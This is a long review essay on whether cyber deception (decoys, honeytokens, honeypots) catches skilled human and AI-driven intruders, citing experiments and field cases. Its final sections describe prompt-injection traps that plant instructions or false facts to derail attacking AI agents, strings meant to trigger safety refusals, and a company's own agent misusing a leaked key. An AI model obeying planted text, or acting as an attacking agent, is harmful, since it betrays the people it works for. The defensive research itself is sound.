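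Senft (2023), in *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, reanalyzed more than 200 gigabytes of the study's network traffic. He also found that decoys worked better when attackers knew about the deception, and his analysis suggests that the effect lasts. This supports the original analysis but isn't a replication, because the data come from the same participants.

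Warned participants set off their first decoy alert after 11.7 minutes on average, compared with 20.6 minutes for unwarned ones (p = .035). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues favor the explanation that the warning made people hurry to find the deception, though they also consider that it may have made decoys worse at delaying people.

Several other measurements fit their view. Warned participants triggered more alerts for broad scanning and aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys (3.4 compared with 1.7). One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." Across both networks, warned participants also took longer to aim that tool at a real machine (175 minutes compared with 129), though the difference was not significant (p = .072).

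But only half as many warned participants tried to log in to a decoy. The researchers interpret this as slower progress. The drop would also fit if some participants had become suspicious of particular machines and moved on, in which case the warning helped them. However, when decoys were present, warned participants misidentified 45 percent more machines than unwarned ones, and nearly all the mistakes in those two groups were decoys taken for real machines. The most likely explanation is that the warning made participants search more widely and commit less to any one machine.

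If warned participants were hunting for deception, they should also have started scanning sooner on the network without decoys. Hourly graphs in Ferguson-Walter's dissertation offer some support for this, as the warned groups set off ordinary intrusion alerts faster, but the dissertation includes no statistical test. The wording of the warning may also matter, since the pilot team started more slowly after a warning that specifically mentioned decoys.

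### How firm are the Tularosa numbers?

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports an average of 1.4 successful exploits for all participants with decoys, but averages of 2.3 and 1.9 for the two groups that make up this total. A combined average has to lie between them. The paper also reports that unwarned participants caused an average of 12,677 alerts of the mildest type but only 12,090 of all types. The researchers removed extreme values before each analysis, so they may have excluded different people each time, but the paper does not say so.

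The paper also prints p-values that don't match its test statistics. It reports that participants in the control group were more likely to try a stolen administrator account than those with decoys and a warning, with a chi-square statistic of 4.48 and p = .0034. That statistic corresponds to p = .034, so the extra zero is probably a misprint, although the summary table repeats it as .003. For the number of commands aimed at real machines, the paper reports p as "less than .01", but the printed statistic gives p = .032. For EternalBlue attempts, the paper reports p = .014 next to a statistic that compares all four groups and corresponds to p = .070. The .014 may come from comparing everyone with decoys to everyone without them.

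The result for reported exploits also depends on the details of the analysis. Ferguson-Walter found only a trend (p = .076) in her dissertation, but the paper published a year later reported p = .011 for the same data.

A larger concern is the number of outcomes tested. The paper's summary table lists 21 distinct comparisons, and the researchers left out others that weren't significant. Even if there were no real effects, 20 independent comparisons would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one result with p < .05. A strict correction for 21 comparisons would require a p-value below about .0024. Only two results meet that threshold, and both compare the number of decoy alerts that warned and unwarned participants triggered. None of the comparisons between networks with and without decoys meets it.

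This correction is probably too strict, because nearly all the differences point the same way and many of the outcomes overlap. An attacker who aims fewer commands at real machines will usually also send them less data and exploit fewer of them. But because of that overlap, the results shouldn't count as 20 separate confirmations. The Tularosa results make it likely that decoys slow attackers down, but they don't establish by how much.

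### Moonraker: when the computer itself lies

*The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested deception inside the machine the attacker was using, rather than decoys placed beside real machines. The software intercepted certain Windows commands and changed what they did or reported.

Their 59 participants were computer specialists at one technology company. They believed that they were evaluating a training video on red teaming, and after watching it they had 2.5 hours to steal a list of running programs from another machine. For 30 of them everything worked normally. The other 29 met a series of obstacles:

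1. When they listed the machines on the network, two of the four targets were decoys.
2. Connecting to a decoy appeared to succeed, but nothing they tried afterwards worked.
3. The first time they copied the necessary program to a real target, the software substituted a different program with the same name.
4. When they scheduled the program to run, it ran five minutes late.
5. When they copied the results back, the file arrived corrupted.

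In the control group, 63 percent completed the task, significantly more than in the deception group (p = .012). Those who finished took an average of 76 minutes without deception and 106 minutes with it, after the researchers subtracted the five-minute delay. Participants in the deception group spent 3.5 times as long trying to get into decoys as they needed to connect to a real target. When the researchers asked them later, only 41 percent of this group thought the system had tried to deceive them. One said, "I couldn't tell if it was me or the network."

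The experiment's design produced part of the effect. The software sabotaged steps that participants had to complete, so they needed more attempts even if they recognized the deception. The researchers also told participants not to use PowerShell, a standard Windows scripting tool, and disabled two other commands that would have let them avoid the altered ones. An experienced intruder could use other tools. In addition, 73 percent of the participants had no red-teaming experience. Shade and colleagues conclude that people without it are poor subjects for this kind of test, since more than a third of the control group failed without any deception.

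The paper also has a statistical inconsistency. It reports that 67 percent of the control group's relevant commands succeeded, compared with 55 percent in the deception group, with p = .013, but the printed test statistic gives a p-value of about .17, so the results for completion and time are better evidence.

### Designing traps around human biases

The testers tended to blame themselves, which led researchers to ask whether defenders could provoke such errors deliberately. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, took up this idea in a program called ReSCIND. According to *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), the program aimed to impede attackers by exploiting their cognitive vulnerabilities.

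*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a ReSCIND project in which 61 people attacked a simulated business network over two days. Only 13 of the network's 38 machines lay on the route to the most valuable data. For 41 participants, the researchers planted "triggers" designed around particular biases. For example, several accounts had names ending in "-adm" and belonged to the administrators' group, but had no administrator powers. An attacker who assumed they did without checking would waste time on them. A note on one machine offered login details that seemed to let attackers skip a slower, more reliable attack.

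Participants who met the triggers made less progress (p = .0495). In the second of the project's two experiments, they aimed 49.5 percent of their commands at machines on the correct route, compared with 67.8 percent in the control group (p = .003). They also set off more intrusion alerts on one closely watched machine.

However, Beltz and colleagues ran the groups at different times. One group with triggers took part in summer 2024, the control group in November and December, and the other group with triggers in early 2025. Differences in recruitment or in how the sessions were run could account for some of the effect. Most participants never got beyond the second of 12 stages, so the experiment provides little evidence about the later parts of an attack. The individual triggers also did not always work as intended. The false administrator accounts did not significantly change how often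 participants interacted with such accounts, or how soon they first tried to gain higher privileges.

Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, had visitors to two security conferences, in Bangkok and Turin, try to break into a website. In one version of the challenge, participants could see log files in which an administration page with no vulnerability appeared in half of the entries and the vulnerable page appeared in only a tenth. The researchers expected people to attack whatever appeared most often in the logs.

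Participants exposed to this kind of trigger spent an average of 31 seconds on pages that weren't vulnerable, compared with 10 seconds for unexposed participants (p = .016). The trigger worked in only one of the two challenges that Hitaj and colleagues designed. A 21-second delay has no practical value by itself, but it suggests that false information can influence where a skilled person looks first. In the log-file challenge, the control group saw no logs, so it is hard to tell whether the misleading proportions mattered or whether any mention of the page would have had the same effect.

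### From hired testers to a state team

Red teamers are a reasonable substitute for state hackers in technical skill, and probably the best researchers can recruit, but they are less suitable in other ways. The Tularosa participants were all from US companies and worked alone, although more than 70 percent normally worked in teams. Only 12 percent said their usual assignments lasted one or two days, while over half said a week or more. Ferguson-Walter thinks the experiment's time limit probably made many of them more aggressive or less careful than usual.

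They also had little reason to be careful. No defenders were watching, and nothing happened to participants who set off an alarm. Participants who faced decoys each triggered thousands of decoy alerts in one day, on average. A state team that expected to lose months of work if it was noticed would be very unlikely to behave this way. So the finding that everyone touched a decoy before exploiting a real machine is not a reliable guide to what an APT would do. Cases from working networks are better evidence on that point.

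The measured delays don't transfer directly to real operations either. Losing 30 minutes matters in a 2.5-hour exercise but not in an operation that lasts six months, unless defenders use those 30 minutes to respond. The experiments had no defenders who could respond.

More time would also help an intruder recognize decoys. Only one Tularosa participant correctly identified any, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. But the simulated network lacked the activity of real users. On a real network, a patient intruder could follow that activity for weeks and use it to avoid the decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues argue that more elaborate decoys would have had a larger effect than their simple ones. They may be right, but they did not test this, and the effect would have to hold against intruders with much more time to examine the decoys.

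An attacker's patience can also help the defender, because small chances of touching a decoy add up over time, just as small chances of breaking in do. If an intruder has a 1 percent chance of triggering an alert each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one alert reaches about 60 percent after 90 days. This only holds if the intruder keeps exploring and does not learn to spot the decoys.

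The findings about uncertainty are the most likely to apply to a state team. In both the pilot and Tularosa, experienced people often blamed themselves or their tools when a decoy did not respond as expected, and knowing that deception was possible did not reliably help them. State hackers presumably share some of these habits, although nobody has tested them. Software agents may not share them. A defender can therefore let an adversary know that decoys exist. But the defender should keep the product, its settings and the decoys' locations secret, because the pilot team escaped detection only after learning what set off the alarms.

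## Has deception caught skilled intruders in real networks?

Decoys have helped to trace a hacker who was selling stolen information to the Soviet Union, and have recorded a well-resourced group exploiting a flaw that the vendor had not yet disclosed. These successes don't show how often decoys would catch such intruders. The largest attempt to find out, by the UK's NCSC, has not yet produced a figure.

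### The British trials

According to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*, the NCSC wanted to know whether decoys can uncover intruders already inside a network, whether they can keep detecting new ones, and whether attackers behave differently when they know that a whole country uses decoys. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC aimed for at least 5,000 decoy systems on the UK internet, 20,000 simple ones inside private networks, 200,000 in cloud environments, and two million honeytokens.

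The agency reported its first results on 15 December 2025, in the NCSC's *Cyber deception trials* (2025). As ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* recounts, the work involved 121 organizations, 14 commercial suppliers and 10 product trials, in settings that ranged from cloud services to operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment). It led to five findings:

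1. Measures of outcomes are hard to produce, and without the right data and context a decoy generates noise.
2. Suppliers use inconsistent terms, so buyers struggle to work out what a product does.
3. Organizations lack impartial advice, real case studies and reassurance that the tools are safe and effective.
4. Badly configured tools may let attackers in as well as miss them, and all tools need regular adjustment as the network changes.
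5. Ninety percent of organizations prefer not to advertise that they use deception, although some evidence suggests that attackers become less confident when they know about it.

The warning that decoys can let attackers in deserves more attention. A decoy is dangerous when it gives more real access than its owner realizes. For instance, a fake administrator account might still have real privileges, and an organization that doesn't know what privileges its accounts have would struggle to notice the mistake.

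None of the five findings measures how well decoys catch intruders. Most of the organizations thought deception could offer real value, especially for detecting novel threats, but an organization whose decoys have raised no alerts can't easily judge whether they work. The reported results omit the number of intruders found, how long each took to touch a decoy, the false alarm rate, the attackers' skill levels, and how many of the 121 organizations ran a product. The trials are therefore much more useful for answering practical questions about buying and running decoys than for answering the agency's own three questions. Suppliers have cited the trials nonetheless. *Beyond the Perimeter*, an article from a company that worked with the NCSC on the program, calls them "impartial, real-world validation" of deception.

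The agency disagrees with most of the participants about secrecy. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, argued on *Canaries in the Wild*, a podcast run by the decoy vendor Tracebit, that being open about a national deployment is part of the strategy, because some adversaries may then wonder whether the UK is a less welcoming place to operate. An individual company could then keep quiet about its own decoys and still benefit from the general suspicion. The experiments with hired attackers give the idea some support, since a vague warning did not help people get past decoys. But nobody has shown that an announcement changes whom attackers choose. It might well send a criminal with many possible victims elsewhere, but a state team ordered to steal one particular design can't switch targets, so an announcement could at most make it slower or more nervous.

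### Two cases close to espionage

The best-known decoy in computer security dates from the 1980s, when a West German hacker used machines at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California to reach US military networks. Two accounts agree that the customer was the Soviet state but differ on how far it directed the hacking. Open Casebook's *The 1985 KGB Hack* says the hacker sold what he took to the Soviets, while *The Impact of Project RAHAB and the Chaos Computing Congresses (CCC)* says the KGB initiated the operation and carried it out through a small group of German hackers.

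Clifford Stoll, who worked at the laboratory, discovered this intruder while looking into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts, not through a decoy. Stoll later needed to keep him connected long enough to trace the call, so he created a folder of impressive but false national security documents as bait, labelled "SDInet". The bait matched the intruder's interests, since Stoll (1988) reports that he searched the computers he entered for words such as "nuclear", "norad" and "sdi", the abbreviation for the US missile defense program of the time. The intruder was still online hours after taking the bait, according to SPYSCAPE's *Cyber-Sleuth Cliff Stoll*, and the trace led to an apartment in Hanover and to Markus Hess, a member of a spy ring.

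Hess was patient and careful in ways that fit the modern definition of an APT. He disconnected whenever he saw a system manager logged in, disabled audit trails where he could, and searched staff email for signs that anyone had noticed him. On one computer he created a privileged account and waited six months before using it. But he mostly tried common account names and default passwords, and he got into roughly 5 percent of the approximately 450 computers he tried. Stoll judged him an experienced programmer but "by no means a 'brilliant wizard'". The case shows that well-chosen bait can hold the attention of a cautious spy, at least one who doesn't know it is there. Because Hess read the staff's email, one careless message about the false folder could have ruined the trap.

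Holding the intruder's attention was also expensive. Stoll put the cost of the computer time, network time and tracking at over $100,000. While the laboratory watched, the intruder kept using its machines to attack others, and Stoll asked whether that made the laboratory a party to those attacks. He defended the decision to keep watching, arguing that shutting the intruder out would have ended the trace without ending his access to the military network. He also thought defenders could extend the method by putting alarms on several kinds of file, such as financial data and military news, to learn what an intruder wants as well as detect him. But he warned against using the method indiscriminately.

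Amazon's case involves a much better equipped attacker. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes how MadPot, the company's honeypot service, recorded attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix's remote-access products before its public disclosure in 2025. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has made a fix available.) Amazon's investigators linked the attempts on this flaw, known as Citrix Bleed Two, to an advanced group with custom malware. The group was also exploiting an undisclosed flaw in a Cisco product that controls who can join a network. CyberScoop reports that Amazon considered the attacker "highly resourced". Amazon did not attribute the activity to a particular state.

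Here a capable group did touch a decoy and so gave away a valuable secret. But the honeypots recorded attacks from the open internet, which is different from detecting an intruder who has been inside a company for months. The group presumably reached MadPot because it was attacking many addresses. If it had used the Citrix flaw against only one defense contractor, Amazon's honeypots would have recorded nothing. Whitehouse describes a comparable case involving criminals in which, according to Tracebit, deception caught a zero-day that a vendor had failed to explain in eight days.

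### Criminals and an unidentified intruder

Microsoft monitors about 25,000 phishing sites a day and enters false login details into roughly a fifth of them, Techzine reports. The logins open false tenants, which look like the cloud accounts of real organizations. Attackers use the logins in about 5 percent of cases, and Microsoft then records the attackers' addresses, browsers, habits and phishing tools. Ross Bevington, Microsoft's "head of deception", described the project at a security conference in Exeter.

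TechNewsWorld's *Microsoft Turns Honeypot Into Sour Grapes for Web Marauders* describes the people caught this way as cybercriminals, and the published percentages don't separate out any state teams. Slashdot's *Microsoft's Honeypots Lure Phishers at Scale* repeats a figure of 30 days before attackers realize the environment is false, whereas CyberInsider's *Microsoft poisons phishing data with fake creds to catch hackers* gives an average of 20 days. Both figures must involve some guesswork, because an attacker who stops logging in may have seen through the deception or just lost interest.

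The 5 percent figure is still unusual because Microsoft knows both how much bait it put out and how much attackers took. It is not a detection rate, though. Phishers may collect far more passwords than they try, so an unused password is weak evidence of whether the thief recognized the trap.

The clearest case of a honeytoken revealing an intrusion that nobody knew about comes from Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. In April 2025 an attacker found a mistake in one of the company's automated workflows on GitHub, a service for storing and developing code. The attacker put a command in the name of a code branch. The workflow ran the command, and a script then exposed credentials, as *Grafana security update* (2025) explains.

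The stolen credentials included false keys to Amazon's cloud service. The attacker checked the credentials with TruffleHog, a public tool that tests whether they work. TruffleHog queried Amazon to find which account each key belonged to, and that query set off the alarm. Grafana Labs had put some false keys where any workflow in the organization could reach them and others in individual repositories (separate collections of code), so the security team could also tell from the alert where the attacker had entered. The team invalidated credentials, disabled workflows and paused all software deployments. By 12 May it had established that the attacker had changed no code and reached no production systems, although secrets in five public repositories had been exposed.

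Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) says the team contained the intrusion within minutes, counted from the alert. The attacker may have been active for some hours before that, since the outline of a Grafana Labs talk dates the attack vector to 25 April and the alert came on the 26th. Success also depended on the company having paid for a version of the tokens that TruffleHog could not recognize. TruffleHog recognizes the free version and doesn't contact Amazon about those tokens, so this attacker's check would not have set off an alarm if the company had used them.

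Grafana Labs has not identified the attacker, who relied at least partly on public tools, and nothing in the case suggests a state was involved. The company cautions that advanced attackers use unusual methods and that tokens are not enough to stop them. An attacker could avoid this trap by not testing stolen keys, or by using only those that other evidence shows to be real.

### A theft with no reported alarm

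The same company suffered a worse intrusion a year later. After the first, it had increased its tokens to tens of thousands and told readers that "there's a tripwire behind every click." On 11 May 2026, malicious code from TanStack, a compromised set of open-source libraries, ran on its systems and leaked more credentials. The company noticed that day and replaced the credentials it believed were affected, but it missed one. An extortion group used that credential to copy all of the company's repositories.

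The detailed timeline in Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) contains no canary alert. The group began copying at 13:28 on 14 May. The security team learned of the ransom demand about 43 hours later, at 08:30 on 16 May, and confirmed the intrusion that evening.

It is unclear whether the tokens failed. Grafana Labs (2026) does not specify what first revealed the malicious code on 11 May, so an alert could have gone unmentioned. But if a token had fired during the copying, the company would probably have learned of the theft before it received a ransom demand. The tokens' placement may explain why none fired then. In 2025 the company kept its false cloud keys among its stored secrets, which GitHub holds separately from the code, so copying a repository does not copy them. However, the group also ran malicious workflows and may have obtained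 some false keys that way without ever trying them. In either case, a criminal gang took everything it wanted, without needing a state's resources, from an organization that had invested heavily in honeytokens.

Some researchers think this is typical. *Cyber Deception for Integrated Energy Systems*, a poster about decoys for electricity networks, describes existing honeypots as good at luring inexperienced attackers but ineffective against sophisticated ones. The project used a commercial platform with decoys designed for energy companies, so the researchers had some reason to stress the weaknesses of older products. The evidence does not fully support either their claim or the opposite claim that a well-placed decoy will catch anyone.

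### Why the successes don't add up to a rate

If a decoy catches the only skilled intruder it has met, that is weak evidence that such decoys work reliably. Even decoys that worked only 5 percent of the time would produce this result in one encounter out of twenty. The evidence is weaker still if nobody would have reported a failure.

If victims publicize only the intruders they catch, the public record can't show how often decoys work. Suppose that 200 skilled intruders enter networks with decoys, the decoys catch 10 percent of them, and the victims publicize half of those 20 catches. The public sees ten success stories. It would see the same number if only 20 intruders had entered, the decoys had caught all of them, and the victims had again publicized half.

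Cases where decoys miss an intruder go unreported for several reasons. Sometimes the intruder is still inside the network. In other cases the victim learns of the intrusion from a customer or the police, and investigators have no particular reason to ask which decoys the intruder passed. Public accounts of long state intrusions rarely mention whether the victim had decoys, so readers usually cannot tell whether decoys failed or were never there. Nobody has published a count of skilled intruders who passed working decoys without touching them.

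Commercial interests also affect what reaches the public. Much of the field data comes from companies that sell decoys, or from large technology companies describing their own security work. Grafana Labs' account of its tokens praises the supplier and recommends Grafana's own alerting product. The account may still be accurate, and the company was unusually candid about its second intrusion. But few suppliers will publish a case study in which a state team copied a customer's files for a year without triggering a decoy.

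The public record could understate how many skilled intruders decoys have caught, even while it overstates how often decoys catch them. If most organizations hide their use of deception, they presumably hide many of its successes too. A defense contractor that caught a state team with a false password would have good reason to say nothing and use the same trick again. Governments may also have a number of such undisclosed cases.

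Whitehouse makes a further claim, that the lack of alerts is itself a valuable signal. How valuable depends on the missing rate. Suppose an organization believes there is a 10 percent chance that a skilled intruder is inside its network, and its decoys stay silent. If the decoys would catch such an intruder 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6 percent,

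which is very reassuring. If they would catch the intruder only 10 percent of the time, the same calculation gives about 9 percent, and the silence has told the organization almost nothing. An organization that assumes the first figure when the second is true has exactly the false sense of security that the NCSC warns about.

### How to measure the misses

Defenders can estimate a decoy detection rate without knowing about every intruder. They start with intrusions discovered in some other way and check how many of those intruders also set off a decoy. For example, suppose ordinary monitoring and outside tips reveal 40 skilled intrusions across a group of organizations with working decoys. If 12 of the 40 intruders also triggered a decoy alarm, the estimated detection rate is 12/40, or 30 percent. If the decoys caught 30 intruders in total, that rate implies about 100 intruders altogether,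 of whom about 42 escaped both kinds of detection. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

The method assumes that avoiding decoys is unrelated to avoiding other detectors, which is unlikely because careful intruders are better at both. Suppose that half of 100 intruders are careless and half are careful, and that decoys and ordinary monitoring each catch 60 percent of the careless ones but only 10 percent of the careful ones. Ordinary monitoring finds 35 intruders on average, and decoys also catch about 18.5 of those, so decoys appear to catch 53 percent of intruders. They actually catch 35 percent overall and only 10 percent of the careful intruders, who matter most here. Investigators would have to sort the cases by skill first, which could leave too few in each group for a precise estimate. Even if all 40 cases were in one group,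 12 decoy detections would be consistent with any true rate from about 18 to 45 percent.

To make this work, organizations would need to report every serious intrusion, however it was discovered. They would need to include where the decoys were, whether their alarms were working, when the intruder entered and when the first decoy alert arrived. They would also need to report false alarms. Few companies will publish all this, but a national agency could collect it in confidence and release only the totals. The NCSC already has a network of participating organizations and plans for tens of thousands of internal decoys. It could also install the decoys at those organizations in random order and compare how quickly organizations with and without them discover intruders. This would show whether decoys lead to earlier discovery or only catch intruders whom other tools would have caught at about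 the same time.

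## Do decoys work against AI-driven intruders?

Software can now carry out much of an intrusion by itself. An AI agent built for this is a language model connected to hacking tools, which reads what a tool returns, chooses the next command, and continues until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency named ARTEX, a framework that lets a team of agents pursue a goal, as the tool attracting most attention. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on honeypots for AI attackers, cites a Microsoft report about a large state campaign that relied on ARTEX.

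### What changes when software does the exploring

An agent can search much faster and more widely than a person, so it is more likely to touch a decoy. In the earlier example of 10 decoys among 1,000 hosts, increasing the number of random probes from 20 to 200 raises the chance of hitting a decoy from 18 percent to 89 percent. According to Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, Google's incident responders found that frameworks like ARTEX give up stealth for speed. In one intrusion, an agent listed more than 110,000 entries from a single company directory.

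The same speed leaves defenders less time to respond. Google reports that one attacker went from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and in one case in 15 minutes, so an alert read the next morning would be too late.

Some of the effects that decoys have on human testers may disappear with AI agents. An agent doesn't get tired or frustrated, so it won't give up on a dead end for those reasons. But each step takes money and computing time, so its budget is limited. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, treat this as a decision problem in which an agent that suspects a honeypot must either keep working on it or move to another host. A decoy can still waste an agent's effort, but the attacker can decide in advance how much to allow.

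Agents also feed whatever text they find into the same model that chooses their next action. A defender can therefore plant text that misleads the agent or reveals that the intruder is an AI.

### A decoy beside the path, and one on it

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested small models against a mock web service that held records. The service had several decoys and a real weakness, a debugging page that leaked the key to the records. In a single attack on each of two decoy setups, a model with 9.7 billion parameters read the leaked key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Decoys depend on the intruder exploring, and an agent that immediately finds a working route doesn't need to explore.

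Ghifiardi then tested a false key in the place where the real one had leaked. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 attacked three versions of the service 20 times each. The model exported the records every time when the leak was open, and never when the leak was closed or a false key replaced the real one. In 19 of the 20 runs with the false key, the model used the key and the service cut the model off.

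Ghifiardi concludes that prevention comes from closing real weaknesses and that decoys add detection. The experiment supports the claim about detection, at least for a small model that had been told which pages to visit. It couldn't have shown that decoys prevent theft, because closing the leak had already reduced thefts to zero.

### Current models on a network with open weaknesses

Tracebit tested more capable models on a network whose weaknesses stayed open. It gave ARTEX agents limited access to a replica of a company's Amazon cloud environment. The replica contained real routes to protected data, canaries (decoys that raise an alert), and nine traps that Tracebit calls Context Bombs. These traps are meant to waste an agent's effort or steer it away from real targets.

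The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without canaries or traps, but in only 11 of 59 runs with them. They touched a canary in all 59 of those runs.

| Model | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective, successful runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | n/a |
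| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |

The agents touched at least one canary in all 59 runs, which suggests that they would probably avoid every canary in no more than about 5 percent of runs. This estimate applies only to the models and framework tested, on a network designed by a company that sells canaries. GPT-6 Astra took about three times as long to touch a canary as the next slowest model. More capable models may search more selectively, but ten runs of one model are too few to tell.

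The times suggest that defenders would usually have had 11 to 45 minutes between the first alert and the first success. Defenders of an ordinary network would probably have less time, because the successful agents had to get past nine traps meant to delay them.

Tracebit's results are compatible with Ghifiardi's. Traps could prevent more on Tracebit's network because the real weaknesses were still there. Most defenders are somewhere between these two cases. They can close the weaknesses they know about and use decoys against an intruder who finds one they missed. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports that research from two other security companies, Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity, also shows that AI models often fall for decoys.

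### When the company's own agents take the bait

Companies now run their own AI agents, which may touch decoys more often than employees do. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but visited the debugging page, used the "leaked" key it found there instead, and was cut off.

In the earlier base-rate example, 83 percent of the decoy's alarms were real because only one harmless session in 100,000 touched it by accident. If careless agents raised that rate to one in 1,000, only about 5 percent of the alarms would be real.

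Ghifiardi therefore recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes. In a test on Google's cloud, a decoy alert led the system to refuse the attacker's requests within about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. An automatic response that affects only one client is also harder for an attacker to turn into an outage.

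### Planted instructions and planted facts

The first defenses designed for AI attackers used prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model will read. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), by Reworr and Volkov, describes an internet-facing honeypot that uses such instructions to make agents reveal themselves. It also analyzes reply times, since a program can respond much faster than a person can type.

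*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), by Pasquini and colleagues, presents Mantis, a system that plants instructions in decoy services to derail an attacking agent or turn its actions against its operator. Counterattacks carry an additional risk because the machine running the agent may belong to another victim. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues presented a broader set of defenses, CHeaT, at USENIX Security in 2025. According to Ghifiardi, CHeaT hides real assets, plants bait, and sets traps suited to AI agents.

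Planted instructions work only while attackers' models follow them. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an attacker could tell an agent to avoid Mantis's known decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, developers increasingly train models and build the surrounding software to resist prompt injection. Tracebit's first Context Bombs were short strings meant to trigger a model's safety refusals, so they also would do little against a model whose safeguards the attacker had removed.

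False information may last longer as a defense than false instructions. A model can learn to ignore a document that tells it to stop, but an intruder still has to use documents to find out what a network contains. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, published in October 2026, describes a fake security report that labelled real, vulnerable resources as canaries. Some agents treated the labels as true and stopped early, leaving those resources alone. With this report as the only added trap, four models (GPT-5.6 Cyber and versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) reached an objective in fewer runs than in the baseline. The baseline already included ordinary canaries, so they can't explain the drop.

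The same report backfired with Astra, which reached objectives sooner when the report was present. This was probably because the report named resources that really were vulnerable, giving an agent that disbelieved the warning a list of targets. With all nine traps in place, however, Astra took nearly nine times as long per run and completed fewer than half as many objectives.

An agent can recognize a trap and still waste effort on it. In one of Tracebit's runs, GLM-5.3 worked through 825 pages of the same six fragments from a decoy service, although it recognized that the service was effectively endless.

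### Agents equipped to recognize decoys

Attackers can also prepare their agents to spot decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) describes an AI security tester that receives a list of clues for identifying honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* reports that the tester correctly identified open-source honeypots 97 percent of the time with the clues and 19 percent without them. By comparison, only one human participant in the Tularosa study correctly identified any decoys. Xie and colleagues found that agents on a test network of real hosts and honeypots could use a honeypot detector to allocate their budget effectively.

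These results are bad news for defenders who install a well-known honeypot with its default settings. They are less relevant to a false password that an organization creates itself, because no public description of it exists. The clues also help an attacker only if the agent doesn't mistake too many real servers for honeypots. An agent that skips every suspicious machine may miss its target, so Rowe and colleagues' trick of disguising real systems as honeypots might work well against it.

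### Documents that trigger an alarm at the AI service

Some intruders send stolen files to a commercial AI service to find out which are valuable. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, propose catching them there:

1. The organization places documents containing a hidden identifier among its files.
2. An intruder, or a careless employee, submits one of them to an AI service.
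3. A filter at the service extracts the identifier and verifies it cryptographically.
4. The service blocks or flags the submission before the model reads it.

The defender can hide the identifier in a real document by changing spaces and characters in ways a reader won't notice. The defender can also have the language model GPT-2 write a false document whose word choices encode the identifier, then add some of the character changes. Identifiers in both kinds of document survived ordinary handling and automatic clean-up in every test. Under deliberate attempts to remove the marks, the system recovered 97 percent of identifiers from the false documents, but combining the marks badly could reduce this to zero. Verification produced no false positives. In a simulated attack by AI-run ransomware, both kinds of document led the filter to block the upload before the ransomware encrypted any files.

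The 97 percent figure measures how well the mark survives, not the chance of catching an intruder. The method works only if the AI company runs the filter, so it can't detect an intruder who runs an open model on their own computers. The NCSC says cheap, capable open models have helped make recent attacks less expensive, and a state team could easily use one.

Defenders can detect attempts to use a fake secret, or honeytoken, without the AI company's help. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* recounts how the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing its own fake secrets. Dragos says that attackers used secrets it had sent to three providers. This exposed people reading customers' prompts rather than AI agents inside a network, but it shows that honeytokens can work after text has reached an outside AI service.

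### Decoys written by language models

Language models can also help defenders, who have long had to choose between a shallow honeypot that is safe and a realistic one that an intruder can take over. A model can imitate a computer's replies without providing a working computer. *SoK* (Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson, 2025) reviews this research and describes the hope that language models would combine realism with low risk. It also covers ways intruders detect honeypots, including some that model-based simulation cannot counter.

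Generated decoys can also adapt during an attack. *Say Shibboleth* describes AgentSnare, which adds fake files and services based on what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap, which gives fake responses that build on one another. This could keep elaborate honeypots from going stale for lack of maintenance. It also creates a new way to fail, since an intruder who creates a file and finds it missing a minute later will know something is wrong. Bridges and colleagues think the technology's real potential lies in deception systems that improve themselves, but they present this as a research direction. Defenders can now produce thousands of plausible documents cheaply, but it's less clear how many additional skilled intruders those documents would catch.

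### What the December 2026 test can show about deception

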